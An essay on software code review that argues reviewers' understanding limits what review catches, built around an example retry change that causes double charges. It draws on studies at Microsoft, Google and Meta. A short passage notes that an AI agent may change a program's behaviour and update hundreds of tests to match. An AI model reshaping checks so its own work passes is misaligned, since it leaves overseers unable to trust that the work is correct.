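# Understanding as the bottleneck in software code review

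## What happens when a code change is reviewed

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed edit to a program, called a change, and judges it before it enters the version that customers use. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and many open-source projects all practise it. The reviewer, usually a colleague of the author, decides whether to approve the change. Reviewers look for mistakes and for better ways to do the same job, and they also learn what the rest of the team is building. To do any of this, they have to work out what the change does. Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a 2013 study of teams at Microsoft, concluded that understanding is the key part of the work. An approval records the reviewer's decision, but it is harder to establish how much the reviewer understood when making it. This question now also applies to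 changes that AI systems write.

### One change, from submission to approval

Suppose an online shop charges its customers' cards through an outside payment company. When a network or bank is down and no answer comes back, the shop's software tries again. It makes three attempts, ten minutes apart, and cancels the order if all three fail. After a bank outage that lasted several hours, customers complain about lost orders. A programmer, Maya, changes 20 lines in one file so that the software makes six attempts and doubles the wait each time: 10 minutes, then 20, 40, 80 and 160. The last attempt now comes five hours and ten minutes after the first.

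Maya has made this edit in her own copy of the code. To get it into the shared copy, she submits it as a change, which is called a "pull request" on the hosting service GitHub. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) divides what follows into a planning phase and a review phase. In the planning phase, the author packages the changed code with a description, someone picks suitable reviewers, and the tool notifies them. Maya writes in her two-sentence description that the shop is losing orders because of long outages, and that the software will now keep trying for about five hours. She picks her teammate Daniel as the reviewer.

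Meanwhile, the shop's automated tests, which are small programs, run the code under fixed conditions and check whether it still behaves as expected. One test replaces the payment company with a stand-in that never responds, then counts the attempts. Maya has already corrected the expected number from three to six. Every test passes, and a green tick appears beside the change.

When Daniel opens Maya's change, the tool shows him the lines she removed and the lines she added, in contrasting colours, with a little of the surrounding code for orientation. CodeFlow, the tool that Bacchelli and Bird watched Microsoft's developers use, has a typical layout: the changed files and the author's description in one corner, the reviewers and their status in another, and the altered code in the middle, where anyone can comment on a particular line. The reviewer can also read the rest of the program, but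 has to go and look for it.

Daniel leaves three comments. He says a variable has an unclear name, asks for another test for an order that succeeds on the fourth attempt, and asks why the waits double. Maya replies that retrying thousands of orders at short, even intervals could overload a bank that is just recovering. She renames the variable, adds the test and submits a second version, and the tests run again. In Davila and Nunes's scheme, a reviewer can accept a change, reject it or ask for rework, which starts a new cycle. Daniel asked for rework the first time, but now he accepts the change, and Maya merges it into the shared code. Three hours have passed since she first submitted it (the review delay), and Daniel spent twelve minutes of that time reading (the review effort).

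### From inspection meetings to review by tool

In 1976, Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* set out a formal procedure at IBM for a team of about four: a trained moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who coded it, and a tester. Members first studied the documents alone to understand the design, its intent and its logic. At the meeting, a "reader" paraphrased the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others listened for errors. The moderator noted each error and moved on, because the meeting was for finding errors, not fixing them. Afterwards the moderator checked the repairs, and if they had changed more than five percent of the material, the whole team inspected it again.

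Inspections were deliberately slow. Fagan allowed for about 150 lines of code an hour in the meeting, in sessions of no more than two hours because teams tired, and for 90 to 100 hours of people's time for a complete inspection of systems software. At that rate, Maya's 20 lines would take eight minutes to read out, but someone would first have to find an hour when four people were free. The benefits could be large. On one program at the insurer Aetna, inspections caught 82 percent of all the errors found by the end of the first six months of use. The work took 46.5 programmer-days against a forecast of 62. That was one project by two programmers, and the forecast came from an estimating program, so the saving is an example and not a rate to expect elsewhere.

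Scheduling was the main burden of inspections for companies. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) looked at AT&T's software for a large telephone switch. A typical release added or changed about half a million lines and could require some 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people. For one release, they estimated that inspections alone had stretched the schedule from 60 weeks to 70. Meetings also suffered because some people let others do the work and some kept quiet for fear of asking a stupid question.

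Researchers then tested whether the inspection meeting was worth holding. *Reducing Inspection Interval in Large-Scale Software Development* (Perry, Porter and colleagues, 2002) reported a series of experiments, several of them at the equipment maker Lucent. In one, with 21 graduate students and 27 professionals, inspections without a meeting found more defects than inspections with one. In another, which ran for 18 months on a live project, two reviewers did as well as four, but one did worse. The team also built a web tool that let people inspect separately and in their own time, and estimated that it cut the calendar time of an inspection by 20 to 25 percent.

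Later tools went further in the same direction. Bacchelli and Bird define modern code review as informal, tool-based and regular. The Lucent evidence suggests that companies lost little by dropping the meeting, at least in defects found, although Daniel reviewed alone, the arrangement that did worst there. But dropping the meeting also removed the paraphrase, in which a reader restated each piece of logic in front of the people who designed and tested it. Those people had a fair chance of noticing a gap in the reader's understanding. Daniel did not have to explain the code to anyone during his twelve-minute review.

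### What it takes to understand a change

In the 1980s Stanley Letovsky recorded professional programmers thinking aloud as they tried to understand a program, and in *Cognitive processes in program comprehension* (1987) he modeled how they did it. In his model, as summarized in *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995), a programmer's mental picture of a program has three layers. The specification layer holds the program's goals, or what the code is for. The implementation layer holds its data and actions, or how the code works. The annotation layer links each goal to the parts of the code that achieve it.

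In Maya's change, the first layer seems to be the aim of saving orders during long outages. The second is the loop that makes six attempts and doubles the wait between them. The third includes how these connect. The five waits total 310 minutes, which is long enough for an order to survive an afternoon's outage. A reviewer can understand one layer without the others. Someone who reads only the description knows the aim, but may assume that the code keeps the old ten-minute wait and tries about thirty times over five hours. Someone who traces the loop but skips the description can confirm that it stops after the sixth attempt without knowing whether five hours is too long or too short.

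Daniel did better than either. He knew the aim, followed the loop and even asked about the doubling. He still missed a problem, because nobody had written down the shop's second goal, which is to charge each customer only once. Every payment request carries a reference number, and if the payment company receives the same number twice, it treats the second request as a repeat and takes no more money. Code in a different file, which Maya did not change, replaces the number after two hours. Under the old schedule the last attempt came 20 minutes after the first, so every attempt used the same number. Under the new one the fifth attempt comes after 150 minutes. Suppose the first request did charge the card, but the outage blocked every reply until after the fourth attempt. The fifth then goes out under a new number, and the customer pays twice. This happens only in a long outage, which is the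 situation Maya wrote the change for. The tests still pass because they check only the number of attempts and the waits between them.

Letovsky's model allows for missing links of this kind. Its "dangling purpose" unit, as von Mayrhauser and Vans describe it, represents a link between goal and code that the reader has not resolved. A reader who notices such a gap can ask about it. Daniel noticed none, so he had no particular reason to keep reading. In von Mayrhauser and Vans's general account of comprehension, programmers keep matching what they know against what they see until they believe they understand the code. They can come to believe this before they actually do.

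Professional programmers sometimes misjudge a line of code because they look only at the code around it. For *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) videotaped six professionals modifying a personnel database program of about 300 lines so that users could restore a record they had just deleted. One programmer, using the existing deletion code as his template, came to a line that added one to a counter. The documentation told him that the counter held the number of changes to the database. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and copied the line. Another part of the program, which he was not looking at, used the counter to determine whether the file needed saving at the end of the session, so restoring a record should have lowered it. The mistake caused only a few unnecessary saves. Letovsky and Soloway blame the habit of interpreting code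 by what lies next to it, together with documentation that left out the distant connection. Six people are a small sample, and they were modifying a program, not reviewing someone else's change. Still, they had good documentation and had to write working code, and a reviewer often has neither advantage.

Experience also seems to count most in the linking layer. In *Mental Representations of Programs by Novices and Experts*, Fix, Wiedenbeck and Scholtz (1993) gave 20 professionals and 20 students who had just finished a first programming course 15 minutes to study a 135-line program, then took the listing away and asked questions about it. On the program's overall goals, the students averaged 5.5 out of 7 and the professionals 6.15, a difference that was not statistically significant. When asked what particular pieces of the code contributed to those goals, the students averaged 2.8 out of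 7 and the professionals 5.2. Getting the gist of a program is therefore fairly easy, but a reader who has it may still be unable to connect it to the code.

### When the author is an AI agent

Maya could have given the task to an AI coding agent, a system that takes a task in ordinary language, edits the files and submits the result. GitHub's agent, Copilot, follows the same steps she did. It opens a pull request, adds its changes and asks for a review, and a person can comment to request revisions, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). If a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that approval from the person who set the task does not count toward the required number, so someone else must approve the change. Daniel would therefore still review the code, but Maya might know it no better than he does.

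Automated checks on Copilot's changes also wait for a person to start them, because the checks may have access to passwords and other secrets. Waiting slows the work, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets a project's administrators remove the wait.

Some agents ask for approval before writing any code. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes an agent that may read files and ask questions but may not modify anything until it has written a plan for a person to review. A plan for the retry change might have three steps: raise the number of attempts to six, double the waits, and update the tests. Each step is sensible, but the reference number isn't in any of them. Approval of a plan can also cover much of the work that follows. Training material from Anthropic describes an "auto mode" for its coding agent,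 Claude Code, in which an engineer approves the plan and the agent then makes each edit without asking again. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the person.

### Understanding and its traces

The tool's record of Daniel's review shows three comments, twelve minutes of reading, one revision and an approval. The review looks careful, and in some ways it was, but neither comments nor reading time reliably shows how well a reviewer understood a change. A comment about a variable's name requires understanding only one line, and ten such comments would not help a reviewer understand the two-hour limit. Daniel might have spent some of the twelve minutes on the telephone, while a colleague who wrote the reference-number code last year could have seen the problem in under a minute. If the limit had been 24 hours, that colleague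 could have understood the change completely and approved it at once without commenting.

Later events are more informative, though they also need interpreting. If a customer pays twice, the shop will learn that Daniel missed a defect, but not whether he never opened the other file, opened it and misread the limit, or knew the limit and added up the waits wrongly.

Anyone who wants to know what a reviewer understood therefore has to find out some other way. For *Code Review Comprehension* (2025), Gonçalves, Rani and colleagues watched 25 real reviews, asked the reviewers to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards, because thinking can't be observed directly. Fix and colleagues took the program away and asked questions. An old variant of inspection, the "active design reviews" of David Parnas and David Weiss, built the questions into the review. Porter and colleagues describe how a document's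 authors gave reviewers questionnaires that they could answer only by studying it carefully, and sometimes asked them to write a piece of the program. For the retry change, it would have been enough to ask what stops the fifth attempt from charging the card again.

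## The view that understanding is what limits review

Daniel missed the double charge because he did not know about the two-hour limit, and he could not have learned about it by reading Maya's 20 lines more carefully. On one view of code review, his case is typical, because what a review can achieve depends mainly on how well the reviewer understands the change, and reviewers usually understand less than the job requires. If so, extra reviewers or stricter approval rules help only if somebody understands the change better as a result. In 2025, Gonçalves and colleagues described comprehension as both the most important skill for reviewers and their greatest challenge. The main evidence for the view comes from Bacchelli and Bird, who compared what people at Microsoft wanted from code review with what they got.

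### What Microsoft's programmers wanted and what they got

Bacchelli and Bird wrote to 100 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's CodeFlow tool and asked for half an hour's notice before their next review. Seventeen people from 16 product teams let a researcher watch. They had worked at the company for between 18 months and almost ten years, and seven were testers. The researchers asked each person to treat them as newcomers to the team, which got most people talking without further prompting. An interview followed. The researchers then took 200 discussions at random from the company's review records and sorted the 570 comments in them by subject. Finally, they ran two surveys to check whether the ideas from the interviews held more widely. They received replies from 165 of 600 managers and 873 of 2,000 programmers, a group that included testers.

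Finding defects was the most common main reason for reviewing, chosen by 44 percent of the managers and the same share of the programmers. Improving the code came next, at 31 percent of managers and 39 percent of programmers. This meant changes to things like readability and consistency rather than correctness. Fewer people put better solutions, shared knowledge or team awareness first, although all but one of the 17 interviewees mentioned learning as a benefit.

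The comments looked different, with code improvements making up 165 of the 570, or 29 percent, split fairly evenly among better coding practice, unused code and readability. Defects ranked fourth of nine categories, with only 78 comments, or 14 percent. Most of these pointed out small logic errors, such as a wrong condition. Six concerned high-level problems and five security. Understanding was the second most frequent category. In these comments, reviewers asked what a change was for or how it worked, and the change's author explained. Daniel's question about the doubled waits belongs in this category, and his remark about the variable name belongs with the code improvements.

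### How a shortage of understanding would explain shallow comments

Bacchelli and Bird considered some simpler explanations for the small number of defect comments. The sample might have been too small, the changes might have contained few real defects, or programmers might have thought of tidying as fixing defects. They rejected these because of what people told them. Some interviewees complained that reviewers looked only for easy errors. Others admitted that they checked for obvious bugs in code outside their own area. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on formatting and missed a security problem.

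Their own explanation starts from how well a programmer needs to understand a change to achieve each purpose of review. They asked the programmers to rate this on a four-point scale. The programmers rated finding defects as the most demanding, followed by suggesting a better solution, and they rated both well above the rest, including code improvement.

Reviewers also find this understanding hard to get. Of the programmers, 798 (91 percent) said unfamiliar files take longer to review. One explained that reviewing even a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading much more code than the change contains. Nobody had asked about understanding in the interviews, but many people named it as their main difficulty, and Bacchelli and Bird could trace complaints about time or scheduling back to it. The tools did little more than highlight the changed lines. To understand a change, reviewers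 emailed its author, tried running the code or, 20 to 40 percent of the time, went to ask in person.

If a lack of understanding makes comments worse, reviewers who know the code should write better ones, and the programmers reported that they do. When asked whether reviewers familiar with the changed files give different feedback, 716 (82 percent) said yes. They said these reviewers comment on subtle defects and better designs, while others comment on naming and style. Bacchelli and Bird inferred that reviewers who understand too little of a change comment on what they can judge, which produces many remarks about tidiness and few about defects. They advised teams that want to catch defects to choose reviewers who already know the code, and authors to supply more context.

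The argument is persuasive because a single cause explains several separate observations. But a lack of effort would also explain some of them. Interviewees sometimes described commenting on style as a way to avoid spending time on a proper review. A colleague who knows the reference-number code well but is in a hurry may leave the same comments as a newcomer who can't follow it. One could reply that people skimp on understanding because it takes so much work, but the two reviewers still need different remedies, since a better explanation won't help someone who doesn't read it.

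Some of this evidence is also weaker than it seems. The claim that understanding takes most of the reviewing time comes from an interview with one tester, and nobody measured the time. The 91 and 82 percent figures are opinions about reviewing, not measurements of it. The 14 percent figure is a share of comments, and because nobody counted the defects in the code, it can't show how many the reviewers missed. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out every change approved without comment. Such changes may be common. *Information Needs in Contemporary Code Review* (Pascarella, Spadini and colleagues, 2018) notes that most changes at Google get no comment beyond the approval itself.

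Bacchelli and Bird observed what reviewers found difficult and what they wrote, and inferred the connection between the two. They did not test what anyone understood when approving a change. They also suggested that small projects, or teams whose members all know the whole system, might not have the problem. In *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, Czerwonka and Greiler, also at Microsoft, argued from the company's experience and data that reviews often fail to find functional problems serious enough to block a change, and that effective review takes people with particular skills. This supports the claim that reviews find few serious defects, but does not establish why.

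### What reviewers need to know and struggle to find out

Tao, Dang and colleagues asked Microsoft engineers what they most needed to know about a code change for *How Do Software Engineers Understand Code Changes?* (2012), published a year before Bacchelli and Bird's paper. They invited 1,279 people and 180 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents said reviewing other people's changes was one of the tasks that most often required them to understand a change, more than named any other task. Respondents also rated 15 questions from 0 to 3 for importance and for how hard the answer was to find. Only the question of whether a change breaks code elsewhere scored above 2 on both. Of the 23 respondents who took part in follow-up emails, 15 fully agreed that this question was important and hard to answer, and three more said it was important but sometimes easy.

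The engineers described two ways to look for an answer. They could run tests, which find a problem only if someone has written a test that covers it. Or they could read all the code that uses the changed part, but the screen that displayed the changes could not search for that code. One engineer added that other components very often rely on undocumented assumptions. Daniel had this problem, since neither the tests nor the review screen showed the two-hour limit.

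The engineers rated the reason for a change as the most important thing to know and also the easiest to find out. This seems to contradict a senior developer who told Bacchelli and Bird that the reason was the hardest part of a review to understand. The follow-up emails may explain the difference, because 17 of the 23 engineers said the reason is easy to find when the author has written an informative description. One remembered a change described only as "refactor code", which means reorganizing code without altering what the program does. The change did much more than that, and he could not work out its purpose. Engineers also struggled with changes that combined several repairs, because they couldn't tell which lines belonged to which repair. Authors can fix both problems by writing better descriptions and submitting smaller changes. But Maya's change was small and well described, and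 her description could not have warned Daniel about an effect she had not noticed.

Most studies of code review rely on the traces that reviews leave in tools, as MacLeod, Greiler and colleagues observed in *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (2019). Pascarella and colleagues used such traces to classify 900 discussions that began with a reviewer's question. The discussions came from three open-source projects, OpenStack (software for running data centers), Android, and Qt (a toolkit for building applications). Reviewers most often asked whether a different solution would work, followed by whether they had understood the change correctly, and then why it was made. Since the researchers picked only discussions that opened with a question, the ranking doesn't show how much of reviewing consists of asking questions. About 18 percent of the discussions got no reply. Among those that did, the median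 wait was under seven hours for almost every type of question. This wait adds to the review delay even if the reviewer does something else in the meantime.

The researchers also showed their ranking to three people at a company that assesses software quality. They agreed with most of it but thought reviewers rarely asked questions to check their understanding. One of them said that in an office, you just go and ask the colleague who wrote the code. Written comments may therefore understate how much work goes into understanding a change, at least where authors and reviewers work in the same building.

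Some reviewers say openly that they are confused. In *Confusion in Code Reviews*, Ebert, Castor and colleagues attributed part of the delay in review to people who do not understand a change or are unsure about its effects. In a longer article, Ebert, Castor and Novielli identified 30 reasons for confusion and 13 ways developers cope with it. The most common reasons, as quoted from their list in the blog post *Is confusion a factor when reviewing a code?*, include a missing rationale and unfamiliarity with the existing code, both of which Microsoft's reviewers had already described.

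Reviewers sometimes approve changes they don't fully understand. *Confusion Detection in Code Reviews*, by Ebert, Castor and colleagues, includes a comment from an Android review in which the reviewer voted "+2", which approves a change in that project's review tool, and added, "Though I don't really understand why ValueObject moved to runtime". The reviewer may have understood everything except the reason for the move, and one example can't show how often this happens. Most reviewers who approve something they don't fully understand probably don't say so in the review.

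### What an approver can vouch for

People who apply this view to AI-written code add a claim about responsibility, that a reviewer can vouch only for the parts of a change they understood. Daniel could vouch for the six attempts and the waits between them, but not that customers would pay only once. In the past a reviewer could partly rely on the author, who had at least thought about the code while writing it. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who warned that with AI it is no longer safe to assume that authors understand their own code. If neither the author nor the reviewer has read the code closely, nobody can vouch for it. On this view, a team should accept no more code than its members can read and understand.

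*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) gives some experimental support to the worry about authors. In the experiment, 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote one short piece of Java code by themselves and another with help from an AI chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and asked the participants to find them, a task they had not mentioned beforehand so that nobody would study the code unusually hard. On average, people found 11 percent more of the errors in the code they had written themselves and finished 20 percent faster. Comprehension was significantly worse among those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task. The exercises were small, the model was modest enough to run on the researchers' own equipment, and the participants were tested as authors, not reviewers.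 But the results give a reviewer less reason to count on the author to know the code if the author generated it with AI.

In *Comprehension Debt*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) wrote that when people wrote all the code, review slowed a team down but also forced a second person to read each change. A senior engineer could review code faster than a junior one could write it, but AI now lets the junior engineer generate code faster than the senior one can check it. AI-written code also tends to look clean and well formatted, which used to be a sign that someone had taken care over it. Osmani concluded that teams can no longer assume that somebody understands the code they have reviewed.

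He considered two ways around the problem and found neither sufficient. One is to rely more on automated tests, but programmers can't write a test for a failure they haven't thought of. And if an AI agent changes how a program behaves and then updates hundreds of tests to match, a person still has to decide whether the new expectations are right. Maya's change shows both difficulties on a small scale, since she had to update one test and nobody had thought to test for a second charge. The other way is to review a written specification and trust the agent to follow it. Osmani objected that a specification leaves many decisions open, and that one detailed enough to settle them all would be more or less the program itself.

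Osmani's argument is stronger than his evidence. He cited an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. The difference is sizeable, but the engineers were learning a library, not reviewing code. Osmani also didn't say how often engineers approve code they don't understand.

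### Comprehension debt and who has to understand what

Osmani defined comprehension debt as the growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it anyone really understands. Programmers already used the term "technical debt" for shortcuts in the code that make later work harder. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) locates technical debt in the code, where people can inspect it, and comprehension debt in people's heads, where nobody notices it until a task requires more understanding than they have.

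The computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey prefers the term "cognitive debt" and applies it to a whole team. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) described a student team that moved quickly until its eighth week, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when she met with them, none could explain why they had made certain decisions or how the parts of the program were meant to fit together. This is one teacher's diagnosis of one team, and messy code may have contributed. In a later paper, *Cognitive Tours* (2026), Storey wrote that a team has cognitive debt when nobody can confidently explain how a system works or predict the impact of a change. By that standard, the shop already had some cognitive debt, at least around payments, unless a colleague of Daniel's knew about the two-hour limit.

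Storey also conceded that software development has never required any one person to understand a whole system. Developers have always used libraries they did not fully grasp and copied solutions from websites. She thinks the gap in understanding now grows faster and is harder to notice. If reviewers had to understand every consequence of a change before approving it, few approvals would ever have been legitimate. A more defensible requirement is that, for each change, someone on the team understands it well enough to alter it safely and the others know who that is. Tavantzis and colleagues similarly locate the risk in understanding that falls short of what the work needs. Daniel's partial understanding would have been fine if the colleague who wrote the reference-number code had also looked at the change.

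### Rules that require understanding

Some programmers want to make understanding a condition of accepting code. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 sources from 2025 and 2026, mostly articles by practitioners, and found several proposals for what they call comprehension gates. The simplest is never to release code you can't explain. Another writer would require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before customers get it. A third proposal is to have the coding agent quiz the developer about the new code and block the change until the developer can explain it. Several writers would apply stricter rules where mistakes do more harm, and one names payments among the areas that most need a person in charge.

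Other proposals limit the amount of code instead. One developer's rule is never to generate more than they can review in one sitting, which would be about 300 lines at the pace of Fagan's inspections. A reviewer reading alone may well go faster, but an agent can produce that much code in minutes. A rule like this therefore gives up much of the speed that makes agents attractive. The people who propose it think the speed is partly an illusion, because someone will have to spend the time later when the code breaks or needs changing.

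Storey says teams should treat understanding as a deliverable, like working code, and set aside time for it. She suggests, among other things, walkthroughs in which developers explain code they did not write. This would restore much of the reader's role in inspection meetings. She warns against letting AI write the explanations, because a team could then have complete documentation without anyone understanding the system.

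These are mostly proposals, and the practitioners' reports do not establish whether such rules reduce defects. Tavantzis and colleagues did not count how many people recommend each practice, because they wanted to describe the range of opinions rather than how common each one is. How well a rule works also depends on the questions people ask under it. Daniel would have passed if he had been asked only to explain Maya's change. One practitioner in the review wants authors to explain how a change could fail as well as how it works. Being asked how the change could fail might have led Maya or Daniel to the double charge.

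Even people who worry about comprehension debt disagree about how much of it is acceptable. Storey notes that some practitioners think developers often don't need to understand the code at all, and compare them to managers, who have always had to trust the people who work for them.

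## The view that an approval can rest on partial understanding

A more moderate view is that Daniel can approve a change he only partly understands if he knows enough about it given the harm it could do, and if other safeguards are likely to catch what he misses. Similarly, a manager can approve a department's spending without checking every invoice because accountants, spending limits and audits also protect the company. On this view, Daniel's approval means that he looked at the change with reasonable care and saw no reason to stop it, not that the change is correct.

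### Review as one safeguard among several

Companies rarely depend on review alone. At Meta, a change usually goes through automated tests as well as review, then reaches users in stages so that a fault affects few people at first. Engineers watch the logs and can quickly revert the change, as Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*.

Suppose the changes a team submits in a year contain 100 defects. Tests catch 60, reviewers catch half of the other 40, and the staged release exposes 14 of the remaining 20 before they reach most customers. Six defects reach everyone. If the reviewers read less closely and catch only a quarter of what the tests missed, and the staged release exposes the same share as before, nine reach everyone. The team may well accept three more defects in exchange for the time saved if the defects are minor, such as misplaced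 buttons, rather than serious, such as double charges.

This sum assumes that each safeguard has a fair chance of stopping a defect that got past the one before. Maya's double charge was unlikely to be stopped, because nobody had thought to test for it. A staged release would reveal the fault only if a long outage occurred during the first stage. Going back to the old code would prevent further double charges but would not return anyone's money. The case for partial understanding is therefore strongest where faults show up quickly and undoing the change also undoes the harm.

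A team can also divide the understanding among its members. Google requires approval from an owner of the code, and separately requires that the code follow the company's conventions, which it calls "readability". One reviewer often covers both requirements, but two can split them. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, describe a tool that suggests the smallest group of reviewers who can meet the requirements for every file in a change. This tool might not have helped Daniel, because it chooses reviewers based on the files a change alters, and Maya didn't alter the file that contained the reference-number code.

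### Code review at Google

Sadowski and colleagues studied why and how Google reviews code and what its programmers think of the process. They interviewed 12 employees, who had worked there for one month to ten years, and watched them review a change while thinking aloud. They also surveyed 98 engineers who had recently submitted a change, and 44 gave valid answers. Finally, they analyzed the review tool's logs for about nine million changes, which more than 25,000 people wrote or reviewed between January 2014 and July 2016.

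*Modern Code Review* reports that one of Google's first employees, who had introduced code review there, said its main purpose was to force programmers to write code that others could understand. Review would also make more than one person familiar with each piece of code. Finding bugs was welcome but secondary. Current employees mentioned teaching, shared norms, preventing accidents and gatekeeping (protecting a team's code from other people's unwanted changes). They expected a review by a project lead to be mostly about teaching and norms, and a review by another team to be about gatekeeping.

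These purposes call for different amounts of understanding. A newcomer who reviews Maya's change to learn how the shop handles payments gains something even without understanding all of it, and someone who checks its style needs to know only the conventions. Neither could vouch for the two-hour limit. A team that accepts such a review as its only approval relies on its other safeguards to find defects.

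Google's reviews were light. The median change altered 24 lines, slightly more than Maya's, compared with 44 at the chipmaker AMD and 263 at Lucent in earlier research. About 90 percent of changes touched fewer than ten files, and more than a tenth altered a single line. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer, and over 80 percent needed at most one round of corrections. The first response typically took less than an hour for small changes and about five hours for very large ones. The whole process took a median of under four hours, while the earlier research had found medians of about 15 to 20 hours at AMD, in three Microsoft projects and in Google's Chrome OS project.

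All 44 survey respondents agreed that code review at Google was valuable, and in Google's own surveys 97 percent of developers were satisfied with the review tool. Respondents were less positive about the review of the change they had just submitted. Twenty-four agreed that it had been a good use of their time, 14 were neutral and six disagreed. Only two said the comments had found a bug. The researchers estimated from activity in the review tool and other software that programmers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing.

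None of this measured understanding. Sadowski and colleagues wrote that earlier studies, and their own experience as engineers, had shown understanding to be a major hurdle, so they looked at other difficulties, such as delays and disagreements. One of them, Bacchelli, had co-written the Microsoft study. The team did try to measure how knowledge spreads. Programmers had seen many more files than they had edited, because they also reviewed other people's changes, but a log can't show what someone remembers of a file. New employees received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving ones. Sadowski and colleagues suggested that reviewers ask fewer questions as they get to know the code. Reviewers may also trust experienced authors more.

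The study shows that a very large company can run a quick, light review process for years and keep its programmers happy with it. One cannot tell from the logs whether reviewers understood what they approved or how many defects they let through.

### Why small changes help

Light review is more reasonable when changes are small. The reviewer has less to read and the author has less to explain. If something goes wrong, the team has fewer lines to suspect and can undo the change without undoing a week of other work. *AI is approving our pull requests*, from the customer-service software company Intercom, describes the company's automated reviewer, which does not approve large changes and requests smaller ones instead. Changes go live an average of 12 minutes after approval and merging, while the author still remembers how they work.

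Czerwonka and Greiler found that reviewers' comments become less useful as the number of files in a change grows, although the drop was noticeable only at about 20 files or more. Nearly all of Google's changes were smaller than that.

But a small change can have distant effects, as Maya's did, and changes are getting bigger. At Meta, the amount of code in each change that a person submitted and merged grew by 106 percent in a year, according to Adams and colleagues. DX's *what are code reviews even for*, a newsletter from a company that studies programmers' productivity, reports that the median pull request grew by 64 percent and attributes the growth to AI. If an agent produces 600 lines where a person would have written 24, the evidence from Google is little help in deciding how to review them.

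### Review effort and review delay

Some companies think the main problem with code review is waiting. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes changes that sit in a queue until a reviewer stops other work to read them. If delay is the bottleneck, better understanding will not remove it.

Delay and effort are easy to confuse because both come in hours. Daniel spent 12 minutes reading during a review that lasted 180. If he had skimmed the code in six minutes, Maya would have had her answer after 174, about 3 percent sooner. If he had read for 24 minutes, she would have waited 192. On these figures, Daniel could double his effort and hardly affect the delay, so a wish for speed is a poor reason to read less carefully. (Some researchers use "review delay" only for the wait before the first response and call the whole period "review duration", as *Mining Code Review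 Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) explains.)

Effort matters more when changes arrive faster than people can read them. Suppose Daniel has an hour a day for reviewing and spends 12 minutes on each change, so he can review five a day. If his team starts submitting six a day, then after 20 working days 20 changes are waiting, or four days of reading. He could stop the queue from growing by spending only ten minutes on each change, so he is under pressure to read less. Meta may be close to this situation. Adams and colleagues report that the number of changes per programmer rose by 51 percent in a year, that AI agents accounted for more than 80 percent of the increase, and that some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

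Meta has been trying to reduce review delays since before AI agents wrote much of its code. Its main measure, Time In Review, counts only the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer to act. In early 2021 the median was a few hours, but the slowest quarter of changes could take a day longer, and Meta (2022) found that people's satisfaction depended on how long their slowest quarter took. The company then tried several ways to get reviewers to start sooner. One feature, which offers reviewers another change as soon as they finish one, raised review actions per day by 17 percent.

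Another tool, NudgeBot, sends a chat message to the most likely reviewers when nobody has acted on a change for a day. *Using Nudges to Accelerate Code Reviews at Scale* (2022) reports a randomized trial with more than 30,000 engineers, in which the nudges cut time in review by 6.8 percent and the wait for a first response by 9.9 percent. Reviewers did not spend significantly more or less time looking at changes. The 6.8 percent reduction was barely statistically significant, but the trial suggests that people can start sooner without reading less. It is less clear whether nudges affect the quality of review. *Nudge* (2020), which describes a similar tool at Microsoft, assumes that they do not but concedes that some people might rush.

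Why some changes wait so long for review remains partly unclear. *Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take* (Chen, Rigby and Nagappan, 2022) found that the best predictor of review time at Meta was the day of the week, because changes submitted near a weekend may wait until Monday. Once weekends were removed, neither the size of a change nor the number of meetings in the reviewers' calendars did much to predict the time. This fits the idea that reviews are delayed mainly because reviewers haven't started them. At Google, though, very large changes waited longer for a first response, which may be because the effort required puts reviewers off.

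### What review costs and what it finds

Czerwonka and Greiler argued at Microsoft that review takes more time than its results justify. Only about 15 percent of reviewers' comments pointed to a possible defect, while at least half were about how easy the code would be to maintain. Programmers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing, and it typically took about 24 hours for a change to get all its approvals. By then the programmer who wrote it had moved on to other work and might introduce new defects when returning to make corrections.

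Czerwonka and Greiler took the six-hour figure from an earlier survey, which Sadowski and colleagues describe as covering open-source projects and relying on people's own estimates. Google's logs show about half as much time. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blog post written in reply, points out that the 15 percent is the share of review comments that concern defects, not the share of defects that reviewers find. The same is true of Bacchelli and Bird's 14 percent. If a change contains three bugs and three of a reviewer's 20 comments identify them, the reviewer has found every bug, though only 15 percent of the comments concern defects.

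Another of their results supports the view that understanding limits review. Code authors judged a third of the comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, and two-thirds by the reviewer's third time reviewing it. Reviewers can evidently learn fast, so a team will get more from their time if it keeps sending a file to the same few people.

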